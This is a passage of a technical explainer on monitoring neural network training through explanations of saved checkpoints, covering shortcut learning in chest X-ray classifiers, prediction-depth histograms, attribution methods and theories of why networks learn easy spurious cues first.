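# Monitoring neural network training with explanations of checkpoints to catch spurious features

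## Why accuracy does not show what a network has learned

In checkpoint monitoring, engineers save copies of a neural network at intervals during training, compute an explanation of how each copy arrives at its outputs, and track how the explanations change. They hope to catch a network that gets right answers from the wrong evidence, such as a chest X-ray classifier that detects which hospital took the picture but very little about the lungs. Accuracy figures often miss this because of how training works. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

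### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out a probability for each label. During training, a program runs a small batch of labelled examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the correct labels. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction and then repeats the procedure on the next batch:

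$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose and gradient descent does not change. The batch size and the number of layers are also hyperparameters. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's parameters at one point in training. Anyone with the file can load it later and run it like a finished network.

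Engineers also hold some examples back from the gradient steps. They use a validation set to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, and a separate test set to measure the final score. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) followed this usual practice in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Where they had patient identifiers, they put 70% of patients in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 20% in the test set, and they stopped training after three epochs without improvement in the validation loss. This guards against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, so that the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises. It does not prevent the network from relying on a peculiarity that all three sets share.

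### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the label for the intended reason and continues to do so after deployment. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. It becomes a shortcut when the model relies on it instead of the core feature.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a more formal definition. It splits each input $x$ into a core part $x^c$, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and testing, and a spurious part $x^s$, whose distribution given the label differs. Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the choice of test data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, point out that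 a network can predict a patient's sex from an X-ray about as well at a new hospital as at the original one. If infection were more common among men at both hospitals, sex would stay correlated with the label and count as core, though it is not a sign of disease in the lungs. The definition therefore still has to include relevance to the task, which is a human judgement.

Shortcuts occur in most kinds of data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags, a quality-control model for sheet metal that used production speed instead of the applied forces, and sentiment classifiers that relied on the distribution of words like "the" and "of". *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes classifiers for collapsed lungs that respond to chest drains. Drains are the treatment, so these classifiers do best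 on patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Suppose a tag from one hospital appears on 95% of the diseased X-rays in a dataset and on 5% of the healthy ones, and that the two classes are equally common. Take the rule "disease if there is a tag, healthy if there is none". On validation data from the same source its accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.95.$$

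Suppose we instead place the tags at random on a fraction $q$ of all images, regardless of disease. The rule then classifies a fraction $q$ of the diseased images and $1-q$ of the healthy ones correctly. Its accuracy is $0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$ for any $q$, the same as random guessing.

The loss curve does not reveal that the network relies on the tag. A network that puts the probability of disease at 0.95 for tagged images and 0.05 for the rest has an average cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classifiers) of about 0.20, down from 0.69 for a network that always predicts 0.5. Training loss and validation loss fall together and level off at the same value, which is what engineers hope to see. If the tags were random, the loss would be about 1.52, more than twice the loss from guessing.

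Compare this rule with an honest classifier that examines only the lungs and is right 95% of the time in every group of patients. On 1,000 validation images:

| Group | Images | Correct by tag alone | Correct by lungs alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased, tagged | 475 | 475 | about 451 |
| Diseased, no tag | 25 | 0 | about 24 |
| Healthy, tagged | 25 | 0 | about 24 |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | 475 | about 451 |
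| All | 1,000 | 950 | about 950 |

The totals are the same. The rows are wildly different, but nobody can draw up the rows without first thinking of the tag.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that training does not favor either of two features that reduce the loss equally well, so a network can learn a spurious feature instead of the intended one. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or even the number of white pixels, and no test on similar images could have shown which it used. It used location, and its accuracy fell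 to chance when the experimenters moved the objects.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. The researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and found that models with matching scores behaved differently under stress tests. For the X-ray classifier, a stress test could measure accuracy separately for each of the four rows of the table, measure accuracy on a new dataset with random tags, or compare the outputs for one image with and without its tag. All of these tests work, but designing them requires already suspecting that the classifier relies on the tag.

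### The same failure in real hospitals

The hospital tag example simplifies a result from Zech and colleagues. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. A network they trained on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai data (34.2%) than in the NIH data (1.2%), so ranking patients by hospital, without looking at any image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

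They then varied the strength of the cue. Each artificial cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%; only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. With 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the familiar hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the cue thus raised the validation-style score while making the classifier worse. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset held only 39 cases of pneumonia. But the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 on the familiar hospitals, once the hospital predicted the disease, is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital.

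DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 detectors the way several published ones had been trained, with positive images from one source and negative images from another. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on data from other hospitals. The researchers had trained them for 30 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, as is common. When the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, this selection method can favour the checkpoint that exploits the shortcut best.

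A network can learn a spurious feature that appears in very few training images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 or more images. One to three such images could be enough for the network to associate the pattern with the class, while accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

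### Kinds of explanation

An attribution is a score for each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, saying how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest recipe, gradient times input, multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how gradients can fail with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output climbs from 0 to 1, but at $x=2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is zero and $x$ gets no credit at all. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients on the straight line from there to the real input:

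$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference in output between input and baseline. In the flat example, $x$ gets its full credit of 1.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) produces coarse heatmaps for convolutional networks, which are image models whose layers scan for local patterns. It uses the gradients of one class's score at the last convolutional layer to highlight the regions that mattered for that class. On the tagged X-rays, a bright corner would suggest that the network relies on the tag.

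Concept directions are found in a network's internal activations. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Subtracting the average point for untagged images from the average point for tagged ones gives a direction for "tag". How far a new image lies along that direction indicates how strongly the tag is present in the activations.

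Another kind of explanation ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures this influence by adding up the changes in a test example's loss each time a given training example is used in a gradient step, and approximates the sum from saved checkpoints. If the most influential examples for a wrong diagnosis all carry the same tag, the tag should be investigated as a possible spurious feature.

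An internal feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable property, even if nobody was looking for that property. Researchers often look for such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

### The monitoring loop

*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) proposed tracking a statistic of the network's representations to find when in training the network starts relying on a shortcut. Monitoring with explanations has the same purpose.

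1. Fix a probe set, a set of inputs that every checkpoint will process. Because the inputs stay the same, changes in the explanations come from the model. For the X-rays this could be 400 held-out images, 100 from each row of the table, if the tag is already under suspicion. Otherwise a random sample has to do.
2. Save checkpoints, more densely near the start, since easy spurious features can pull ahead of core ones early, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows in a simplified model.
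3. Explain every checkpoint with the same method and the same settings.
4. Compare the results. The change in attributions on the probe set from one checkpoint to the next is the explanation drift. If the corner's share of the total attribution went from 3% to 40% within an epoch, that would deserve a look. Drift by itself is no fault, because a network that starts to use the lungs drifts too.
5. Test the suspicion by changing the input or the network and measuring the output. How much the output changes when a feature disappears or changes is the model's reliance on it.
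6. Decide whether to carry on, or to change the data, the hyperparameters or the architecture.

DeGrave and colleagues computed heatmaps for finished networks, and these often highlighted the markers that show the left and right sides of the body. To test whether the networks relied on these markers, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the markers, and by more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

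Skipping the test is risky even when the explanation seems to show that a network relies on a spurious feature. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component of an image network that concentrated on the corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After they trained the whole network further on X-rays, the component still did so in 121 of the 123. They attribute this to the text remaining predictive, so that the loss never penalised concentrating on it. When they switched the component off in a diagnostic classifier, 5% of predictions changed, and they changed no more often for the affected images than for the others. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the result fits equally well with a classifier that hardly used the text.

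A warning is most useful when it comes early. Its lead time is the number of training steps between the warning and the point where ordinary measurements show the problem. Accuracy on data from the same source would never show the network's reliance on the hospital tag, so lead time in that case has to be measured against a test on outside data.

### Why look at training at all

Even a careful audit of the finished network is not enough, argues Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training. *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) is Saphra's critique of methods that examine only a model's final state, which the title names. Saphra argues that these methods invite just-so stories, in which a researcher finds a neat structure and assumes that it has a function. Some structures may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, useful early in training and unused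 later. Others may be side effects that never had a use, and some may matter only because a later structure needed them to form.

In one of Saphra's own projects, coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which generalised differently. The team nearly concluded that training runs get stuck in one cluster or another, but one cluster might simply have held the slower runs, on their way to the better one. The finished models were not enough to tell which explanation was right. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others crossed over.

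The same applies to the X-rays. If the finished network has a direction that responds to the tag, that direction may be the main basis of the diagnosis, or it may be left over from the first epoch, with the network now relying on the lungs instead. A record of the tag's influence at each checkpoint makes one explanation more likely than the other but proves neither, and Saphra is explicit that causal claims need interventions. A good audit after training might well be enough to keep a bad classifier out of a hospital. Monitoring during training could add the chance to stop a bad run early, and some idea of when the shortcut arose and from which data.

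Saphra says that checking several checkpoints involves "very little overhead", which is true for small networks. The pneumonia classifier of Zech and colleagues had 6,963,081 parameters, or about 28 megabytes at four bytes each, so saving a checkpoint for each of 30 epochs would take less than a gigabyte. A checkpoint that can be used to resume training is about twice as large, because their optimiser keeps a running value for every parameter. But the largest model that Fel and colleagues used had 32 billion parameters. At two bytes each, one checkpoint takes 64 gigabytes and a hundred take 6.4 terabytes.

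The amount of computation depends on the explanation method. Gradient times input needs one gradient calculation per image, so explaining 400 probe images at 30 checkpoints takes 12,000. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 per image; at 50, the same job takes 600,000. Training for 30 epochs on 100,000 images takes 3 million gradient calculations, so gradient times input adds about 0.4% to the computation and integrated gradients adds about 20%. Both methods produce 12,000 heatmaps, which is more than a radiologist would review.

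## Easy spurious features and the order in which a network learns

A spurious feature in the training data does not always damage the classifier. Networks tend to learn easy patterns before hard ones, and may never use a cue that is harder to learn than the intended feature. A monitor can therefore measure how early a network arrives at its answers, both in training and in its stack of layers, which is simpler than a heatmap.

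### When a spurious feature does harm

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, call a spurious feature harmful for a given model if breaking its correlation with the label would make the task harder for that model. Otherwise they call it benign. In symbols, the feature $s$ is harmful for the model $M$ when

$$\Psi_M(X, y) < \Psi_M(X, y \mid do(s)).$$

Here $\Psi_M(X, y)$ is the difficulty, for $M$, of predicting the label $y$ from the input $X$ on the training distribution, and $do(s)$ is an intervention that sets the feature without regard to the label. For the hospital tag, the intervention would put tags on X-rays at random. If diagnosis then becomes harder for the network, the tag was harmful.

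Suppose a classifier is trained to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. In the training set, every even digit has a composite number in the corner of the image and every odd digit has a prime. The corner number predicts the label perfectly, but the network ignores it because telling primes from composites is harder than reading one digit. A white patch on every odd image would predict the label just as well, and the network would use the patch because it is trivial to detect.

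The same patch can be harmful to one architecture and benign to another. In another example from Murali and colleagues, even digits have a white patch at the bottom left and odd digits have one at the bottom right, while in the test data the position is random. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has separate weights for every pixel, learns to associate the position with the label and does badly on the test. A Deep Set cuts the image into pieces, processes each piece separately and combines the results in a way that ignores where the pieces were. It can register that there is a patch, but every image has one, so the patch is useless to it. (A Deep Set also discards the arrangement of the pen strokes, so this immunity has a price.)

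The researchers tested the idea on Dominoes, a type of dataset in which each image has one picture above another. The bottom picture is the core feature, such as a coat or a dress. The top picture is the spurious feature, such as a handwritten 0 or 1, and it always matches the label in training. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, four times on each combination, then measured its accuracy with the top half blanked out. The numbers in brackets are each dataset's mean prediction depth, roughly the number of layers a network needs to reach its final prediction, so a higher number means a harder dataset.

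| Spurious half | Core half | Validation accuracy (%) | Core-only accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photos (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST clothes (3.9) | 99.12 ± 0.27 | 98.95 ± 0.30 |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST clothes (3.9) | 99.95 ± 0.05 | 50.75 ± 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10 photos (6.8) | KMNIST characters (5.0) | 98.91 ± 0.16 | 98.30 ± 1.08 |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | KMNIST characters (5.0) | 99.97 ± 0.05 | 50.48 ± 2.64 |
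| CIFAR-10 photos (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.74 ± 0.07 | 99.50 ± 0.66 |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.97 ± 0.04 | 68.78 ± 20.03 |

Core-only accuracy stays above 98% when the spurious half is harder than the core half, even though the spurious half predicts the label perfectly. It falls to about 50%, which is chance for two classes, when the spurious half is clearly easier. Validation accuracy does not reveal this drop, and for each core dataset it is even higher for the network with the easy shortcut.

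In the last row, the white patch is easier than the digits, yet core-only accuracy averages 69%, with a spread of 20 points. Murali and colleagues explain that the two features are close in difficulty (1.1 and 2.2), so the random initialisation determines which one the network learns. One run at 99% and three at 59% would produce exactly this mean and spread. When two features are similarly difficult, knowing which is easier is therefore not enough to predict which one a particular run will rely on.

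### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth to measure how much of a network a given input needs. After each layer they attach a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN probe. The probe takes the activations for the input, finds the $k$ training examples with the most similar activations at that layer, and returns their majority label. Prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the probe's answer no longer changes. Murali and colleagues write it as

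$$\text{PD}(x) = \min_k \{\, k \mid f^{k}_{knn}(x) = f^{i}_{knn}(x) \ \text{for all } i > k \,\},$$

where $f^{k}_{knn}(x)$ is the answer of the probe after layer $k$. (The $k$ in this formula counts layers. The number of neighbours is a separate setting, 30 for Baldock and colleagues and 29 for Murali and colleagues.)

Suppose a network has six layers and we run two diseased X-rays through it, one with a hospital tag and one without. At each layer we count how many of the 29 nearest training images are diseased:

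| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untagged X-ray | 12 | 18 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 28 |
| Tagged X-ray | 27 | 28 | 28 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

A majority is 15 or more. For the untagged image, the six layers answer healthy, diseased, healthy, diseased, diseased, diseased. Layer 2 gives the final answer, but layer 3 reverses it, so the prediction depth is 4. For the tagged image, every layer gives the same answer, so the depth is 1.

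At an early checkpoint many images have no meaningful depth, because the last layers have not yet separated the classes. Murali and colleagues therefore treat a probe's output as invalid if the diseased share of the neighbours is within 0.1 of one half, which means a count of 12 to 17 out of 29. If any of the last three probes is invalid, the depth is undefined. Easy examples therefore appear in the depth histogram first. After one epoch, for example, the tagged image might already have a depth of 1, while the untagged image has counts of 15, 14 and 16 in the last three layers and so no depth.

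Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depth behaves like a measure of an example's difficulty. Depths were low for typical, clear images and high for confusing or mislabelled ones. They agreed well between random seeds and between similar architectures, but less well between convolutional networks and an MLP. Baldock and colleagues also trained 250 copies of a convolutional network (VGG16) on each dataset and found that, on average, the network learned the examples with low depths in the fewest training steps. A monitor needs this link between the order in which a network learns examples and the order of its layers. The work did not study spurious features.

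### Peaks in the early layers

Murali and colleagues argue that if easy features appear early in training and in the early layers, a harmful spurious feature should produce an early peak in the histogram of prediction depths. Their simplest test used KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. They added a white patch to every image, at a position that depended on the class. A VGG16 trained on these images had a mean prediction depth of 1.06, compared with 5.25 for one trained on the original images. On characters without patches, the network trained with patches was about 8% accurate, slightly below chance, while the one trained on the originals was about 98% accurate.

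The next experiments used two chest X-ray datasets. One followed DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 dataset in taking each class from a separate source. In the other, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 90% of the healthy images from another. On both datasets, DenseNet-121 networks, which have 121 layers, had a very high peak in layers 1 to 4 by the second epoch. Heatmaps for layer 4 highlighted regions outside the lungs, which helps to identify the cue. Both diagnoses are hard for people, so a network that settles its predictions for most images within four layers is probably using something other than the disease.

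An experiment with photographs of cows and birds is more informative because it had a control, which the X-ray mixtures lacked. In the biased version, 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. A ResNet-18 reached 97.2% accuracy on the training images but 59.9% on test images that reversed the association, and its depth histogram had a peak at layer 1. In the balanced version, where each animal appeared equally often on each background, the histogram shifted towards the later layers and accuracy on the reversed test images rose to 80.2%. Balancing the backgrounds is close to the intervention $do(s)$ in the definition, so the researchers compared both sides of the inequality.

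The experiment on pneumothorax (collapsed lung) is the most realistic, because the chest drains in the NIH dataset are a real spurious feature. In the first epoch the histogram had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed during the rest of training, while the third grew as images with undefined depths settled there. Murali and colleagues attribute the first two peaks to chest drains and other artefacts, again with the help of heatmaps. The finished network had an AUC of 0.94 when the diseased patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not.

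Both AUC figures use the same healthy patients, so the gap comes entirely from the diseased ones. But doctors tend to drain the larger collapses, which are easier to see on an X-ray, so a classifier that ignored drains might also do better on patients who have them. The bias could also run the other way. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) points out that popular X-ray datasets often contain images taken after treatment, and by then the drain may have removed much of the air. Severity could therefore account for some of the 20 points, or it could make the drain's effect look smaller than it is. Comparing patients with collapses of the same size, or editing the drain out of the image, would help to separate the effect of severity from that of the drain.

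The drain labels are also uncertain. The NIH data don't include them, so Murali and colleagues trained a separate network to detect drains, using X-rays and radiology reports from another collection, and applied it to the NIH images. Random errors by this detector would mix the two groups and shrink the gap, but errors that depend on how sick the patient is could either widen or shrink it.

The same reservation applies to their comparison of depths. The mean depth was 53.4 in a version of the NIH data where every diseased patient had a drain and 75.3 in a version where none had. The drains would explain the lower mean, but so would large lung collapses that are easy to see.

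The prediction depth histogram showed suspicious peaks within two epochs on every dataset, while training accuracy and overall AUC never revealed the problem. But someone with reliable drain labels could also have computed the two AUC figures after the first epoch, so the main advantage of prediction depth in this case is that it doesn't need those labels.

The method also works with cruder measures of difficulty. Murali and colleagues trained an ensemble of linear models on the character images and measured the average entropy of their outputs, which is low when the models are confident. The entropy was 0.107 with the patches and 1.04 without them. This check does not use the deep network, so it could run before the main training starts. It would presumably catch only cues that a linear model can learn.

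They also offer a theoretical reason why networks prefer the shallow cue. Encrypting the input does not change its mutual information with the label, although it may make the task impossible in practice. Usable information counts only what a given family of models can extract. Murali and colleagues prove that if most examples in a dataset with the spurious feature settle early, and most examples in a dataset without it settle late, a convolutional network can extract at least as much usable information from the dataset with the feature as from the one without it. The proof assumes a well-trained network, limits on how much information each layer adds, and a clear gap between the two sets of depths, so it does not apply when the depths overlap, as they do for the patch and the digits in Dominoes.

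### Why the easy cue comes first

Networks tend to favour simple patterns, and researchers call this simplicity bias. The experiments above show the bias but don't explain it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) derives it for a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches.

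Each input in their model is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1 x_2$, so it is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither number alone predicts the label better than guessing. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of examples. Those examples form the majority group, and the others form the minority group. The remaining numbers in each input are noise.

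At the start the weights are small and random. The gradient immediately favours $x_3$, because $x_3$ correlates with the label by itself. A neuron can learn XOR only to the extent that its random weights already point towards the right combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both features grow exponentially at first, but the fixed push towards XOR is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 100 for $d = 10{,}000$ inputs. After a short time, of order $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps for learning rate $\eta$, the network's answer on typical inputs is the value of $x_3$.

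Learning the cue then slows the learning of XOR. In each gradient step, each example is weighted by $1/(1+e^{m})$, where the margin $m$ measures how confidently the network classifies the example correctly. At the start, $m$ is 0 and the weight is 0.5. Once the network has used the cue to reach a margin of 5 on the majority examples, their weight is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. These examples also contain the XOR pattern, but they contribute almost nothing to learning it. The minority examples keep their large weights, but there are few of them.

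LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if the cue were absent, its accuracy for large $d$ approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. The theorem covers two-layer networks with binary inputs, one core feature and one spurious feature, trained on fresh examples at every step. It also requires very large batches and an extreme correlation, in which the share of exceptions $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log(d)$.

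A tag that is wrong on 5% of images, however large the dataset, does not meet that last condition. For constant $\lambda$, the researchers offer simulations and a simplified calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs, ten neurons and enough exceptions, the weight on the cue rises quickly, overshoots and then falls. Around step 500, several neurons learn XOR. The network ends up with some neurons for XOR and others for the cue, although a feature can remain in a network without much effect on the output.

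The calculation follows a single representative neuron from the moment when its weight on the cue has levelled off. The weight on XOR starts at $w_0$ and overtakes the cue after about

$$t = \frac{\log(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{2\,\eta\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

steps. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $w_0 = 0.001$, this is about 530 steps if 5% of the examples contradict the cue and about 1,690 if 1% do. The exact numbers mean little for a real network. But they show that a warning in the first epoch can be correct at the time and still be a false alarm about the finished model, because the core feature may overtake the cue later if the data contain enough exceptions.

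A very early checkpoint can mislead in the other direction. LaBonte and Muthukumar discuss Just Train Twice, a method that starts a new training run with more weight on the examples an early checkpoint got wrong. If engineers save that checkpoint before the network relies heavily on the cue, its errors may have little to do with the minority group.

### Training as a game between examples

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, study the long-run outcome of training. They assume that the network already contains two separate subnetworks, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each training example is a player, and its strategy is which subnetwork its gradient mainly trains. The payoff is the drop in the example's own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs gain players in the next round, and players occasionally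 switch at random.

The payoffs depend on how much training each subnetwork has had ($w_1$ for core, $w_2$ for shortcut) and on a number $\gamma$, unrelated to the one above, for how much the strategies interfere with each other. Li and colleagues start one simulation with $w_1 = 0.02$ and $w_2 = 0.4$, because networks learn shortcuts first. With $\gamma = 0.5$ as an illustration, their formulas give:

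| Strategy of the example | Update trains the core subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Every example would gain more if all examples used the core strategy (1.18) than if all used the shortcut (0.59), because the network has barely learned the core feature and there is more loss left to remove. But with these numbers, an example does better with the core strategy than with the shortcut only if more than 57% of the examples already use the core strategy.

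With full-batch training, where every step averages over the whole dataset, a few examples that switch to the core strategy are always outnumbered. Li and colleagues prove that the whole population then ends up on the shortcut strategy, in the limit of long training and very rare random switches. With small batches, several core-strategy examples can land in the same batch by chance, where they get the high payoff, and the strategy spreads. If the dataset is large enough and agreement on the core strategy has a higher payoff than agreement on the shortcut, the whole population ends up on the core strategy.

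The proofs rest on strong assumptions. Besides the two ready-made subnetworks, they require the strategies to be orthogonal, equally strong, and at a constant angle to the direction of the update. The batches in the model contain "effective" examples, weighted by their gradients, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these batches do not correspond exactly to real ones. The proofs also concern the limit of infinite training, so they give no estimate of how long the process takes.

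They checked the model on a version of MNIST where 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green. The network learned colour quickly and the digits later. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour and random noise in the images increased it, which both fit the theory. Other results support the theory less strongly. On new images with the same colour pattern, the fully trained network scored 97.10% after full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128. Colour alone would give 90%, so even the full-batch network must have classified at least 71% of the exceptions correctly, which is far from the pure shortcut state that the theorem predicts. To test the assumption about subnetworks, they retrained the last layer separately for digits and for colour, and found that it used three of its 32 neurons for digits and a different one for colour. But they retrained it with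 a penalty that pushes weights to zero, which favours small sets of neurons whether or not the assumption is true.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut wins under SGD with batches, while Li and colleagues prove that batches favour the core feature, but the two results apply to different settings. The batches in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem are so large that the randomness almost averages out, which makes it closer to the full-batch case. The theorem also covers a limited stretch of training, whereas Li and colleagues' game describes the limit of training. Together, the two theories make it plausible that networks learn easy cues first and that the data and the batch size influence whether those cues remain dominant. Neither theory addresses which layer a cue appears in, because a two-layer network has no useful distinction between shallow and deep, and depth plays no role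 in the game. Support for the claim about layers comes from measurements like those of Baldock and colleagues.

### From "early and shallow" to "spurious"

The definition of a harmful feature compares how difficult the task is for the network with and without the spurious correlation. A histogram of prediction depths measures only the difficulty with the correlation. To infer that something is wrong, an engineer also needs to estimate how difficult the task should be without it.

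Without that number, an early peak is not evidence of a shortcut. Plain MNIST digits have a mean depth of 2.2 because they are easy to tell apart. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions with low depths are more likely to be correct on held-out data, so an early peak would ordinarily be a good sign. They also found that retrained networks tend to agree on these examples even when the shared answer is wrong. Low depth is therefore stronger evidence that other networks would give the same answer than it is that the answer is right for the intended reason.

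Murali and colleagues use human experience to judge how early a network should settle on a prediction. Radiologists find pneumothorax difficult, so a network should not settle on a diagnosis as early as layer 4. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) computes prediction depth alongside an estimate of human difficulty, based on how often human annotators disagree with the correct label. These two measures would allow a more systematic check, in which images that people often mislabel but the network settles in its early layers would be good candidates for inspection. Human difficulty is an imperfect guide, however, because a network may have a valid method that people lack, and on such a task the check would flag every good model.

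Comparing networks avoids this problem. One could train a second network on X-rays from a single hospital and see whether the early peak disappears, as it did when Murali and colleagues balanced the backgrounds of the cows and birds. This requires another training run, and someone has to guess that the hospital is the issue.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because some shortcuts do not appear in the early layers. Boland and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to detect pneumothorax on X-rays with an artificial cue that matched the diagnosis perfectly. The cue was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. They attached linear classifiers to the intermediate layers and compared their confidence with that of classifiers on the same layers of a network trained on clean images. The earliest layers were already extremely overconfident when the cue was noise,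 but there was little overconfidence until the later layers when it was a square.

The networks relied on both cues almost completely. Boland and colleagues compared the share of diseased patients detected when the cue matched the training pattern with the share detected when the cue contradicted it. The difference was 1.000 for the noise and for a square in a fixed position, and 0.991 for a square in a random position. A difference of 1 means that the network found every diseased patient in one group and none in the other. A monitor that checked only the first few layers could have missed the squares.

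This seems to conflict with the result for the white patch on the Japanese characters, which was also local but produced a depth of about 1. However, the patch takes up much more of a 28 × 28 character than a small square does of a 224 × 224 X-ray. The probes also differ. Boland and colleagues average each layer's activations over all positions before classifying them, which dilutes a small square but not noise that covers the image, so some of the delay may come from the probe. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, still supports the general pattern. It used prediction depth to locate shortcuts in several architectures and found that the depth at which a shortcut appears correlates with its visual complexity.

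Shortcuts that are about as hard to learn as the core feature are even harder to detect. Breaking the correlation would leave the task roughly as hard as before, so they count as benign under the definition and the histogram looks normal. The last row of the Dominoes table suggests that a network may still rely on such a feature in some runs but not in others. Rare shortcuts, like the patterns that Yang and colleagues planted, would be just as hard to find this way, because they could not visibly change a histogram of the whole dataset, however early the network learned them.

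## Following input attributions from one checkpoint to the next

A peak in the early layers suggests that a network has found something easy, but Murali and colleagues still needed heatmaps to find out what it was. By computing attributions at every checkpoint, an engineer can see which parts of the input gain importance. To get one number per checkpoint, the engineer can measure either how much the attribution scores have changed since the last checkpoint or what share of them falls on a particular cue. Measuring change is more convenient because the engineer doesn't have to name a cue, but it reveals much less about shortcuts.

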